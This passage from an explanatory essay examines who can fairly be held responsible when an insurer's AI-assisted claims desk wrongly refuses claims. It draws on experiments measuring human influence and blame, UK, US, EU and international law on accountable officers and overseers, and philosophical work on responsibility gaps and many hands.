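X is the person's action and Y is the system's output. H now stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, not the Kruskal-Wallis statistic. H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is how uncertain an observer would be about the action before seeing the output, and H(X|Y) is how uncertain the observer would still be after seeing it.

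Suppose the insurer's system recommends refusing half of all claims, and a reviewer overrides 5% of its recommendations to refuse and 5% of its recommendations to approve. Before an observer sees the recommendation, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards the entropy is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the reviewer's share is 29%. A reviewer who always follows the recommendation has a share of zero.

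The share measures a reviewer's influence, not their judgement. A reviewer who ignored the system and decided every claim by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%, so a high share does not prove that a reviewer had control or knowledge in the philosophers' sense. A share near zero is more informative, though a reviewer who independently reaches the same answers as an excellent system will also have a low share.

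Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who acted as quality inspectors. Each student saw rectangles of varying length and decided whether each one stood for an intact or a defective item, with help from a classification system that showed a red or green light. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and everyone used both an accurate and a less accurate system. The table compares the share the students actually had with the share they would have had if they had made the best possible use of the system.

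| Student's task | System | Best share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students with the hard task and the accurate system had nearly four times the influence they should have had, and would have done better by following the light every time. A second experiment, with 30 students, found a similar result (their share of influence was 43%, and the best share was 12%). These students overrated their own ability, the opposite mistake from approving everything. Overrating may be more common in a short laboratory task, where people get a point for each right answer and are told immediately when they are wrong, than on a claims desk, where they rarely find out.

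The second experiment also included a system that distinguished the two kinds of item just as well but was set to flag far more items as defective. With this system, the students' share rose to 85%. Whoever sets a system's threshold can therefore change how much its users contribute without changing anyone's skill. At the insurer, the vendor may set the threshold, but it has no letter on the original chart.

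Students who had contributed more also felt more responsible. Across the six combinations of student and system, average felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual share. But this is based on only six averages, and a further analysis suggested that the ratings depended mostly on how good the system seemed and less on what the student had contributed. A reviewer who thinks the model is excellent may therefore feel little responsibility for its decisions, however much influence they have.

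*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found even less of a connection between feeling responsible and behaviour in partially automated driving. The expected links, such as with how often drivers took over, did not appear in the data. The drone experiment supports this, since people felt responsible for a crash that none of their options would have prevented. An organisation should measure what its named people do and treat what they feel as a separate matter.

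The share is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who contributed what to one family's refusal. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, later proposed two measures for a single past event, one of how much the person added to the information behind the decision and one of how reasonable their action was. The second is closer to what an investigator needs, because it concerns the quality of the choice as well as its influence.

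### Whom observers blame

When something goes wrong, the people who assign blame often know only part of what happened. Several experiments have given participants more of the facts to test whether their blame follows actual control.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a story in which a car drives itself for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. In some versions the driver is paying attention, and in others they are looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming. Participants rated distracted drivers as much less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, yet held these drivers slightly more responsible than attentive ones, by about ten points out of 100. They did not shift any responsibility to the car or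 its maker, and on average rated the maker's responsibility more than 50 points below the driver's.

Blame tracing can justify part of this, because a driver who decides to read the news has chosen to be less able to take over. Holding a daydreaming driver responsible is harder to justify, since the task makes most people's minds wander, but participants did not treat the two drivers significantly differently. The question was about responsibility in a broad sense, so some participants may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job, not that the driver was to blame.

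The 2026 conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments with 780 people that tested the tracking and tracing conditions directly. In the scenario, a hospital's AI triage system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. They blamed the nurse about as much when each decision needed her approval as when she only monitored the system and could step in, and much less when she had no part in its decisions. When the system failed the tracking and tracing conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but their rating of the nurse did not change.

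Observers' judgments of blame can depend on who chose what. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts, and varied who had decided on this. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
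| User chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the user over a third less when the hacking was no longer the user's idea. Blame did not fall further when the goal was not the user's either, so even a user who had decided nothing about the crime received a good deal of blame. When the story also included the developer, participants thought the user had contributed less to the harm, but not that the AI had contributed less. Many also blamed the AI, though on most philosophical accounts an AI cannot deserve blame.

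These experiments measure what people think after reading a short story, and a court or a board of inquiry would hear much more evidence. But they suggest how the public might judge the insurer's reviewer if the family's case reaches the newspapers. Readers who learned of the quota and the model's faults might blame the head of claims and the vendor more without blaming the reviewer less. In the triage experiment, that kind of information increased blame for the people who had designed and commissioned the system but did not reduce blame for the nurse, much as one would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

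## How law tests a named person's knowledge and power

A court or regulator usually has to establish what a person knew and could have done before fining or imprisoning them. Some laws apply this test to the holder of a post after something has gone wrong. Others require an organisation to appoint someone with enough knowledge and power for the post, and penalise the organisation if it chooses badly.

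### A supplier's letter

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018, is the nearest thing to a role chart with legal force. Each of a firm's most senior managers has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out for the regulators the parts of the business that manager answers for. The manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure those parts comply with the regulators' requirements.

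The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, applied this rule to Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved to a new computer platform, and its online, telephone and branch services failed. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the move. He also managed the bank's relationship with SABIS, the sister company that built the platform, and had run SABIS's Spanish arm before joining TSB.

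On 5 April, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers, one of which had not yet arrived. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he told TSB's board that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers did not include the letter.

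The PRA concluded that the letter was partly a statement of good intentions and that Abarca had relied on it too heavily. He knew that some tests were outstanding, and SABIS had already struggled with the few services that moved early. The PRA set his fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly.

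Abarca seems to have met both conditions for blame, at least for failing to press SABIS. He had enough power, since he had been instrumental in postponing the move the previous autumn. He did not know that the platform would fail, but he knew enough to see that he should ask more questions. A head of claims is in much the same position if they accept an updated model because the vendor writes that testing will be finished by the launch.

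Abarca was less clearly to blame for the failure itself, which resulted mainly from faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA held that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it could establish a breach of the rule without showing that tougher questions would have exposed those faults. If tougher questions would not have exposed them, he is like John on the beach, who is to blame for not trying. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the findings.

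The regulators have to prove that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps. A 2013 law would have reversed this burden, so that when a firm broke a rule, the manager in charge of that area would have had to prove that they took reasonable steps. Parliament replaced the provision before it took effect. Under the 2013 version, a manager who relied on an AI system that nobody could fully explain might have found this very hard to prove.

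Fines on individuals under the regime are rare. The regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Even so, *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes Abarca's later fine as the first the firm knew of for an individual's conduct.

### Reasonable steps with AI

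The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which runs the regime jointly with the PRA, has not written separate rules for AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* records that David Geale, an FCA executive director, told the committee that senior managers should demonstrate that they understood and controlled the risks in their areas. This is very close to the knowledge and control conditions. Geale saw no need for a new senior post for AI.

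Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reports that in January the committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance, including on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI.

In July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) lists the review's five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, "Approver", AI prepares a decision and a human signs off on key steps, and at the fifth, "Observer", AI carries out approved actions while a human monitors. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the review found that a manager's accountability probably remains clear when people only monitor the system, but is harder to exercise. Firms would also struggle to produce evidence of meaningful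 human control, and therefore to show that the manager took reasonable steps.

The insurer's claims desk is formally an Approver arrangement. But the reviewers confirm most refusals without reading them, so it is closer to the Observer level, and probably worse, because nobody monitors the overall pattern either. A regulator who relied on the job descriptions would put the desk at the wrong level.

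The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that Rundle thought they shed little light on what the regulators expect. In November the FCA set out its approach to AI agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that accountability stays with the regulated firm and its senior management, even when another company supplies the technology. This makes clear who is accountable but gives little detail about what they must do. Abarca's case is more specific, and suggests that a manager should ask which tests are finished, reassess a supplier that has had problems, and let the board read the supplier's own words.

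Simmons & Simmons explain that a bill introduced in May 2026 would remove statements of responsibilities from statute and let the regulators decide when firms must provide them. In July the bill was still in the House of Lords. If the regulators required fewer statements, they would find it harder to show what a manager had agreed to answer for.

### The officer who did not know

Ignorance is a much weaker defense under American food and drug law. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In late 1971, federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the government wrote to Park about them. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found that conditions had improved, but there was still evidence of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He said he had been told that the Baltimore vice-president was dealing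 with the problem, and that he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3. The prosecution had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he knew about the rodents in March or meant any harm. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

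The Court allowed a defence of powerlessness. If an officer produces evidence that he could not have prevented or corrected the violation, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he could have. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the law requires a very high standard of foresight and vigilance, but nothing "objectively impossible".

The doctrine therefore keeps the control condition and drops most of the knowledge condition, but knowledge still mattered at Park's trial. In 1970 he had received a similar letter about a Philadelphia warehouse, and the Court held that the jury could hear about it because it suggested he had reason to know he could not simply rely on his subordinates. The dissenters thought the judge should have told the jury that it had to find negligence to convict.

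Judges still disagree about whether the doctrine requires negligence. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose egg company had caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty, and the government accepted that it had no evidence they knew the eggs were contaminated. The three judges wrote separate opinions, partly because they disagreed about negligence.

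The doctrine applies to food, drugs and some other hazards such as water pollution, so it would not cover the insurer. If a similar law covered insurance, a head of claims who could have suspended the system might be guilty even without knowing about the fault in burst-pipe claims. A head of claims who needed the chief operating officer's signature to suspend it, and asked for it but did not get it, would have a good defence.

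### Commanders

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers commanders whose forces commit war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. A military commander is criminally responsible if all of the following are true:

- The forces were under the commander's effective control.
- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.
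- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crimes or about to commit them.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities.

Control here means more than rank. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which applied a similar rule, took it to mean the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, so a general whose orders nobody obeys may lack it. The knowledge test is more lenient for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

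The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba shows how a verdict can depend on the word "reasonable". Bemba led a Congolese militia whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country from a distance. They added that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not use hindsight to list what he might have done.

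The same warning applies to investigators at the insurer. It is fairer to judge the head of claims by what a competent person in that job would have done with the information available at the time. After a family has lost its home, it is easy to think of a report the head of claims could have requested.

Article 28 probably does not cover autonomous weapons directly, because it concerns crimes committed by a commander's forces and a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would need to show that the person who launched the weapon was guilty under the statute's other provisions, which generally require intent and knowledge. A commander who should have known that a weapon was unreliable, but did not, might therefore escape conviction more easily than one who should have known that his soldiers were killing civilians.

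### Choosing an overseer who can oversee

The EU's AI Act of 2024 tests oversight arrangements before harm occurs. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Baum and colleagues, an overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the article requires both epistemic access and causal power. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, which bears on self-control.

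Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Marking someone as accountable (A) on a role chart does not meet this requirement if the person lacks any of these. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, which is hard to fit into a chart with one A per row.

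Neither article limits how many decisions an overseer may handle. Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, so a company might argue that it can set its own quotas. But the article also requires organisations to support their overseers, and that support could reasonably include enough time for each decision.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. The Act does not fine the overseers, which seems fair because they have little say in their training or workload.

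These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act in July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not deciding home insurance claims, so the insurer's system would probably fall outside these articles even then.

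### When a human's involvement counts

Data protection law may already apply to the insurer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

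Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rule by having somebody click Confirm. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, and the person must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it.

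The company has to show that its reviewers meet this standard. In a 2023 case before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court held that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

The insurer would have trouble here too, because its reviewers can change a decision and may be competent to do so, but cannot consider all the relevant data in 84 seconds per file. If a refusal that leaves a family without a home counts as a decision based solely on automated processing, the family can ask for someone to examine the claim properly, without anyone having to prove that the reviewer was at fault.

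### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to make humans "meaningfully accountable" for agents, divide responsibilities among their own teams and outside suppliers, and require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an agent does something irreversible. It also recommends training overseers to recognise common failures and auditing whether their oversight works. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal, although a court might one day treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

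### Comparing the tests

| Regime | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | Who proves it | Is fault required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers | What a reasonable holder of the post would find out | Take reasonable steps in their area | The regulator | Yes, but carelessness is enough |
| US responsible corporate officers | Nothing about the violation itself | Prevent or promptly correct it | The prosecution, once the officer has produced evidence of powerlessness | Judges disagree |
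| Rome Statute, military commanders | That the crimes were happening or about to, or enough that they should have known | Control the forces effectively | The prosecution | Yes |
| EU AI Act, overseers | The system's capacities and limits, and how to read its output | Disregard, reverse or stop it | Mostly the company, through its records | The overseer faces no fine |
| EU data protection law, reviewers | The relevant data about the case | Change the decision | The company | No, because the test concerns the decision |
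| Singapore's framework | Common ways in which agents fail | Approve or reject important actions | Nobody, as it is voluntary | No penalty |

All the regimes in the table require the named person to have some real power, but they treat ignorance very differently. None that can punish a person follows Zimmerman and Rosen, who trace blame for ignorance back to a choice the person believed was wrong. The rule for civilian superiors comes closest, because it requires conscious disregard. The British rule and the rule for military commanders fit George Sher's view better, since both can apply to someone who did not know but should have.

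This agreement does not show that Sher is right about blame, because legislators also want to deter carelessness and protect the public. The PRA, for example, can increase a fine as a deterrent. Someone who thinks Park did nothing blameworthy can still believe that his conviction made supermarkets cleaner.

The regimes that punish individuals mostly reach people near the top of an organisation. Only the other three cover a claims reviewer, as someone the company must equip properly. Participants in the hospital experiment did almost the reverse, blaming the nurse just as much when they learned of failings above her. But a senior manager usually sees no individual files, so the law has to judge them on how they ran the whole operation. None of the six sets a figure for how many decisions one person can properly oversee, so a regulator, a court or the company has to work that out for each desk.

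## Whether anyone always meets both conditions

Every law that can punish the holder of a post assumes that somebody had real power over what went wrong, and most assume that this person knew of the danger or should have known. When an AI system causes harm, there may be no such person. If so, an organisation that tests every row of its role chart will sometimes find nobody who meets both conditions, and will have to name someone accountable who would not deserve blame.

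### Learning machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave such cases their name. Matthias, who worked at a university computing centre in Germany, started with ordinary products. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because you had no reason to expect it. An operating manual does something similar for a machine. It tells operators what the machine will do, which gives them control over it and so responsibility for it. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that goes on learning after its sale. The argument runs roughly like this:

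1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if they could control and foresee its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot do this well enough.
3. Nobody else is in a better position.
4. So it is not fair to blame anybody for what a learning machine does.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn the building's traffic by trial and error, and one leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

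Most philosophers accept that blame requires control and knowledge, but Matthias holds demanding versions of both conditions, on which the person must know the particular facts surrounding the act and have alternatives to choose from. Fischer and Ravizza, whose account of control he cites, think blame doesn't require alternatives. Capacitarians such as George Sher think it is enough that the person should and could have known those facts.

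Makers cannot foresee a learning machine's particular acts, but it is much less plausible that they cannot foresee the types of harm it may cause. Matthias considers the reply that makers can predict errors statistically, and rejects it because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee against a bad one. But blame does not require such a guarantee. Dan, the drunk driver, is open to blame even though he did not know whether he would hit anyone. The maker of a robot that changes its own gait can foresee that it may run too fast near a child, and can cap its speed without knowing which gait it will find. The lift's maker could likewise have it answer any call within five minutes. Makers who give up control of the details of a machine's behaviour can still set limits on it, and are open to blame if they set none.

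Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its programmer has tuned it to raise false alarms so that it seldom misses a cancer, and a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible, and blame does seem unfair. But the programmer foresaw the false alarms and chose to accept them, so the excuse is that the choice was reasonable, not that the programmer lacked control or knowledge. The head of claims can have the same excuse for accepting a known error rate.

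The argument also leaves out most of the people in a large organisation, including those who chose the insurer's model, set the quota and decided how many reviewers to employ. Nor does the model learn while in use. It changes when someone at the vendor decides to replace it.

In some cases nobody meets both conditions. Suppose the vendor tests a new version properly and the insurer audits it every week. The model starts refusing claims from one valley because of a quirk in how local builders word their reports, and the audit catches this after four days. Nobody is to blame for the refusals during those four days. This is a responsibility gap, but Matthias describes an older case that troubles him much less. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible,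 and society bears the loss.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later split the responsibility gap into four, concerning culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. A company might find no one to blame for the refusals in the valley and still be able to explain them in public.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described an older problem that does not depend on machines. He observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands.

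The insurer has the same problem. The vendor releases a new model after a short test. The model-risk manager sends a cautiously worded warning. The finance department refuses to pay for more reviewers, the head of claims raises the quota, and a reviewer clicks Confirm. Each can say that their part was small and that somebody else's mattered more. The problem is worse when knowledge is divided, as in the army whose programmers understood the weapon while its commanders accepted responsibility for it. But it may be hard to identify the people to blame even when there are several.

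The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a group can sometimes be responsible for a decision when none of its members is. Duijf and Van De Putte, in *The problem of no hands* (2021), call such cases responsibility voids and note that a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma is central to the dispute about them. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates the puzzle with a vote that leads to a pay cut. The insurer's directors could face the same puzzle if they vote separately on whether the model is accurate, fair and secure, and approve it only if it is all three.

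| | Accurate? | Fair? | Secure? | Would approve the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approved |

All three directors oppose the model, but the board approves it. If the model then harms someone, each director can truthfully say that their own votes amounted to a refusal.

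### Braham and van Hees on voids

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, used game theory to work out when individuals are responsible for what they bring about together. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if three things are true:

- They chose their conduct themselves.
- It was a cause of the outcome by Porter and colleagues' broad test, as a necessary element of a sufficient set.
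- They had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause.

The last condition involves knowledge because it depends on the probabilities the person assigns to what others will do. Braham and van Hees define the "avoidance potential" of an option as the probability that choosing it would not make the person a cause of the outcome. A person who caused the outcome is responsible for it if another option had a higher avoidance potential than the one they chose.

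Suppose the directors instead hold a single majority vote on the model, and all three vote yes. All three votes are causes of the approval, even though no single vote changed the outcome, because any two yes votes are enough for approval and each vote is a necessary element of such a pair. If each director thought the others equally likely to vote yes or no, there was a 75% chance that at least one other would vote yes, so voting yes had an avoidance potential of 0.25. Voting no had an avoidance potential of 1, since a no vote cannot help cause an approval, so all three directors are responsible.

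Braham and van Hees argue in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) that the discursive dilemma need not create a responsibility void. A director who wanted to stop the approval could have voted no on a point they thought the model met. There is a void only if such tactical voting is morally impermissible, which it arguably is for a director whose vote is recorded as a finding about safety. But a director can also ask for a final vote on the model as a whole, and one who notices that everybody is against it and says nothing is to blame for staying silent.

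Other voids arise from limits on what people can know. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and they go to different places out of two equally likely ones. Neither could have made a choice that was more likely to succeed, so neither is responsible for the failure to meet. Similarly, two night-shift reviewers who cannot contact each other might both pick the same one of two queues and leave the other unattended, though blame for that may lie with whoever designed the shift.

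Braham and van Hees then prove a theorem about decision procedures with at least three possible outcomes. No procedure can have all of these features:

- There is no dictator, meaning a person who can force any outcome.
- There are no voids, so somebody is responsible for every feature of every outcome.
- There is no fragmentation, so everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features.

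Fragmentation is quite ordinary. For example, a committee splits its votes evenly between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Alice and Ben both study social choice, so the member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie, an econometrician. Braham and van Hees conclude that organisations should prevent voids and accept fragmentation.

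A role chart that makes one person accountable (the A), with "yes or no authority", treats that person as a dictator in the harmless sense of someone who can decide the matter alone. If they can't, the theorem implies that we should expect voids or fragmentation of responsibility. The insurer's revised chart deliberately fragments it, making the vendor's release manager answerable for announcing changes and the head of claims answerable for the files that nobody reads.

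The result does not refute Matthias, because Braham and van Hees assume that people know which outcomes follow from which combinations of choices and are unsure only about what others will do. One way around this is to treat the AI model as another player whose moves are uncertain. Suppose the model is wrong on one recommendation in twenty, and a reviewer has no time to read the file. The reviewer has a 5% chance of causing a wrong decision by confirming and a 95% chance by overruling, so a reviewer who confirms is not responsible for getting the family's claim wrong. But a reviewer who confirms a refusal is certain to be a cause of the family's not being paid, and could have avoided this by overruling, so the reviewer *is* responsible for that. Under the formal account, the verdict depends on how one describes the outcome, as it did in Jeff the Jerk's case.

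### Where Beckers disagrees

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Sander Beckers (not the Beckers of the driving study) accepts the general approach but changes both its causal and its epistemic condition. In one example, two assassins fire at the same victim. The first bullet kills him, and he falls out of the path of the second. Only the first assassin caused the death, but Beckers argues that Braham and van Hees cannot show this, because their games leave out the steps between people's choices and the outcome. His causal models include those steps. He also requires that some alternative act would not have caused the outcome by the same route.

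The disagreement about knowledge matters more for blame. Suppose two assassins each control a switch that is enough to set off a bomb, and the second thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his on. Because of the wiring, turning on the second switch will be a cause of the explosion only if the first stays off, which has a 40% chance. Leaving the second switch off will be a cause if the first is turned on, which has a 60% chance. On Braham and van Hees's test, the second assassin therefore does the right thing by turning his switch on. Beckers finds this absurd, since doing so raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

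Beckers therefore puts the outcome first. A person who caused a harm is responsible if they could have made it less likely. If they could not, they are still responsible if another option would have made them less likely to be its cause. This second part covers firing squads, where each of ten marksmen may know that the prisoner will die whatever they do, but each is responsible for choosing to shoot. The rule seems right for offices too, because it does not reward people who avoid causing a harm themselves by making it more likely.

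Beckers wants a definition that applies to AI systems as well as people, so he treats any act that results from a program's correct operation as under the system's control. He also says that responsibility in his sense is weaker than blame. An AI system could therefore be responsible for the family's refusal by his definition, but Matthias's gap in blame would remain.

### A theorem about loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further than Matthias and present a mathematical proof that, in some systems of people and AI agents, no fair division of responsibility exists. They lay down four axioms for a fair division:

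- **Attributability.** Only those whose acts affect an outcome may have a share of responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share may exceed the probability that they could give to the outcome, knowing what they knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity.** Somebody's share must be more than trivial.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's "compound autonomy" by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, calculated with the same entropy measure Douer and Meyer used. The theorem applies only to loops, in which people and AI agents keep responding to one another. If AI output only goes to people who review it, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the AI is. The insurer's claims desk falls outside the theorem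 for this reason, unless the model adjusts to the reviewers' decisions as they make them.

Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop that contains both people and AI agents, and let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in it. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of the loop respond to one another. Nobody outside affects them, so by Attributability only the *n* members can have shares.
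2. To predict such an outcome, each member has to predict what the AI agents will do, and a fraction Λ of this is hidden from them. So nobody can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ, and by Foreseeability nobody's share can exceed 1 − Λ.
3. Together the shares come to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires them to come to 1. This is possible only if Λ is no greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

Above that threshold the axioms contradict one another. Non-vacuity plays no part in the contradiction.

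Suppose the insurer replaces its desk with a loop of three members: a reviewer, an agent that assesses claims and an agent that sets payments, each adjusting to the others through the day. The less autonomous agent acts outside what the reviewer would approve 90% of the time, and its beliefs are 80% independent, so its compound autonomy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is above the threshold of about 0.67 for three members. Each member can bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility, so the three together bear at most 0.84, and at least 0.16 belongs to nobody. The table compares this loop with three hypothetical systems from Tibebu and Shemtaga and with a version of the insurer's loop that has a fourth member.

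| System | Members of the smallest loop | Compound autonomy | Most the shares can add up to | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 3 | 0.175 | 2.475 | 0 |
| Trading firm | 3 | 0.621 | 1.137 | 0 |
| Trading firm, more autonomous | 3 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.10 |
| Insurer | 3 | 0.720 | 0.840 | 0.16 |
| Insurer with a fourth member | 4 | 0.720 | 1.120 | 0 |

If the theorem is right, audits and explanations cannot close the responsibility gap unless they reduce the agents' autonomy. An organisation above the threshold has to reduce that autonomy, blame somebody for more than they could foresee, or leave some responsibility unassigned.

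The last row of the table is odd because adding a fourth member removes the obstacle to a fair division, even though it makes the problem of many hands slightly worse. That member could be a clerk who passes files from one agent to the next. The model also allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. If only people can deserve blame, the reviewer is the only candidate in the loop, and 0.72 of the responsibility is left over instead of 0.16.

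### Common outcomes and rare ones

The proof depends on a mistaken step from hidden information to a low probability. A person who knows nothing about how an outcome came about can still be almost sure of it if it happens nearly every time. Suppose an audit shows that the insurer's loop refuses 95% of claims for burst pipes. A reviewer with no idea how the agents reason can still give the next such claim a 0.95 probability of refusal, far above the supposed limit of 0.28. People use information about a case to decide how far to move from the usual rate, so without it they stay at that rate. Tibebu and Shemtaga include the usual rate in a formula in their appendix, where the limit is the outcome's ordinary probability plus a term that depends on information, but they leave it out of the main proof.

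Even if the theorem is restricted to rare outcomes, the Foreseeability axiom causes trouble in cases without any AI. Suppose Dan's drunken drive home had one chance in a thousand of killing a pedestrian, and it did. The axiom limits his share of responsibility for the death to 0.001, and since nobody else was involved, the other 0.999 belongs to nobody. It is much more plausible that Dan is fully to blame because he knew, or should have known, that he was running a serious risk. A person needs enough foresight to be blameworthy, and how much is enough depends partly on how bad the harm would be, as Timpe's jugglers show.

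Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested their result on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found that the unassigned share appeared exactly where the formula predicted. They acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not its fit to real organisations.

### Is responsibility a pie?

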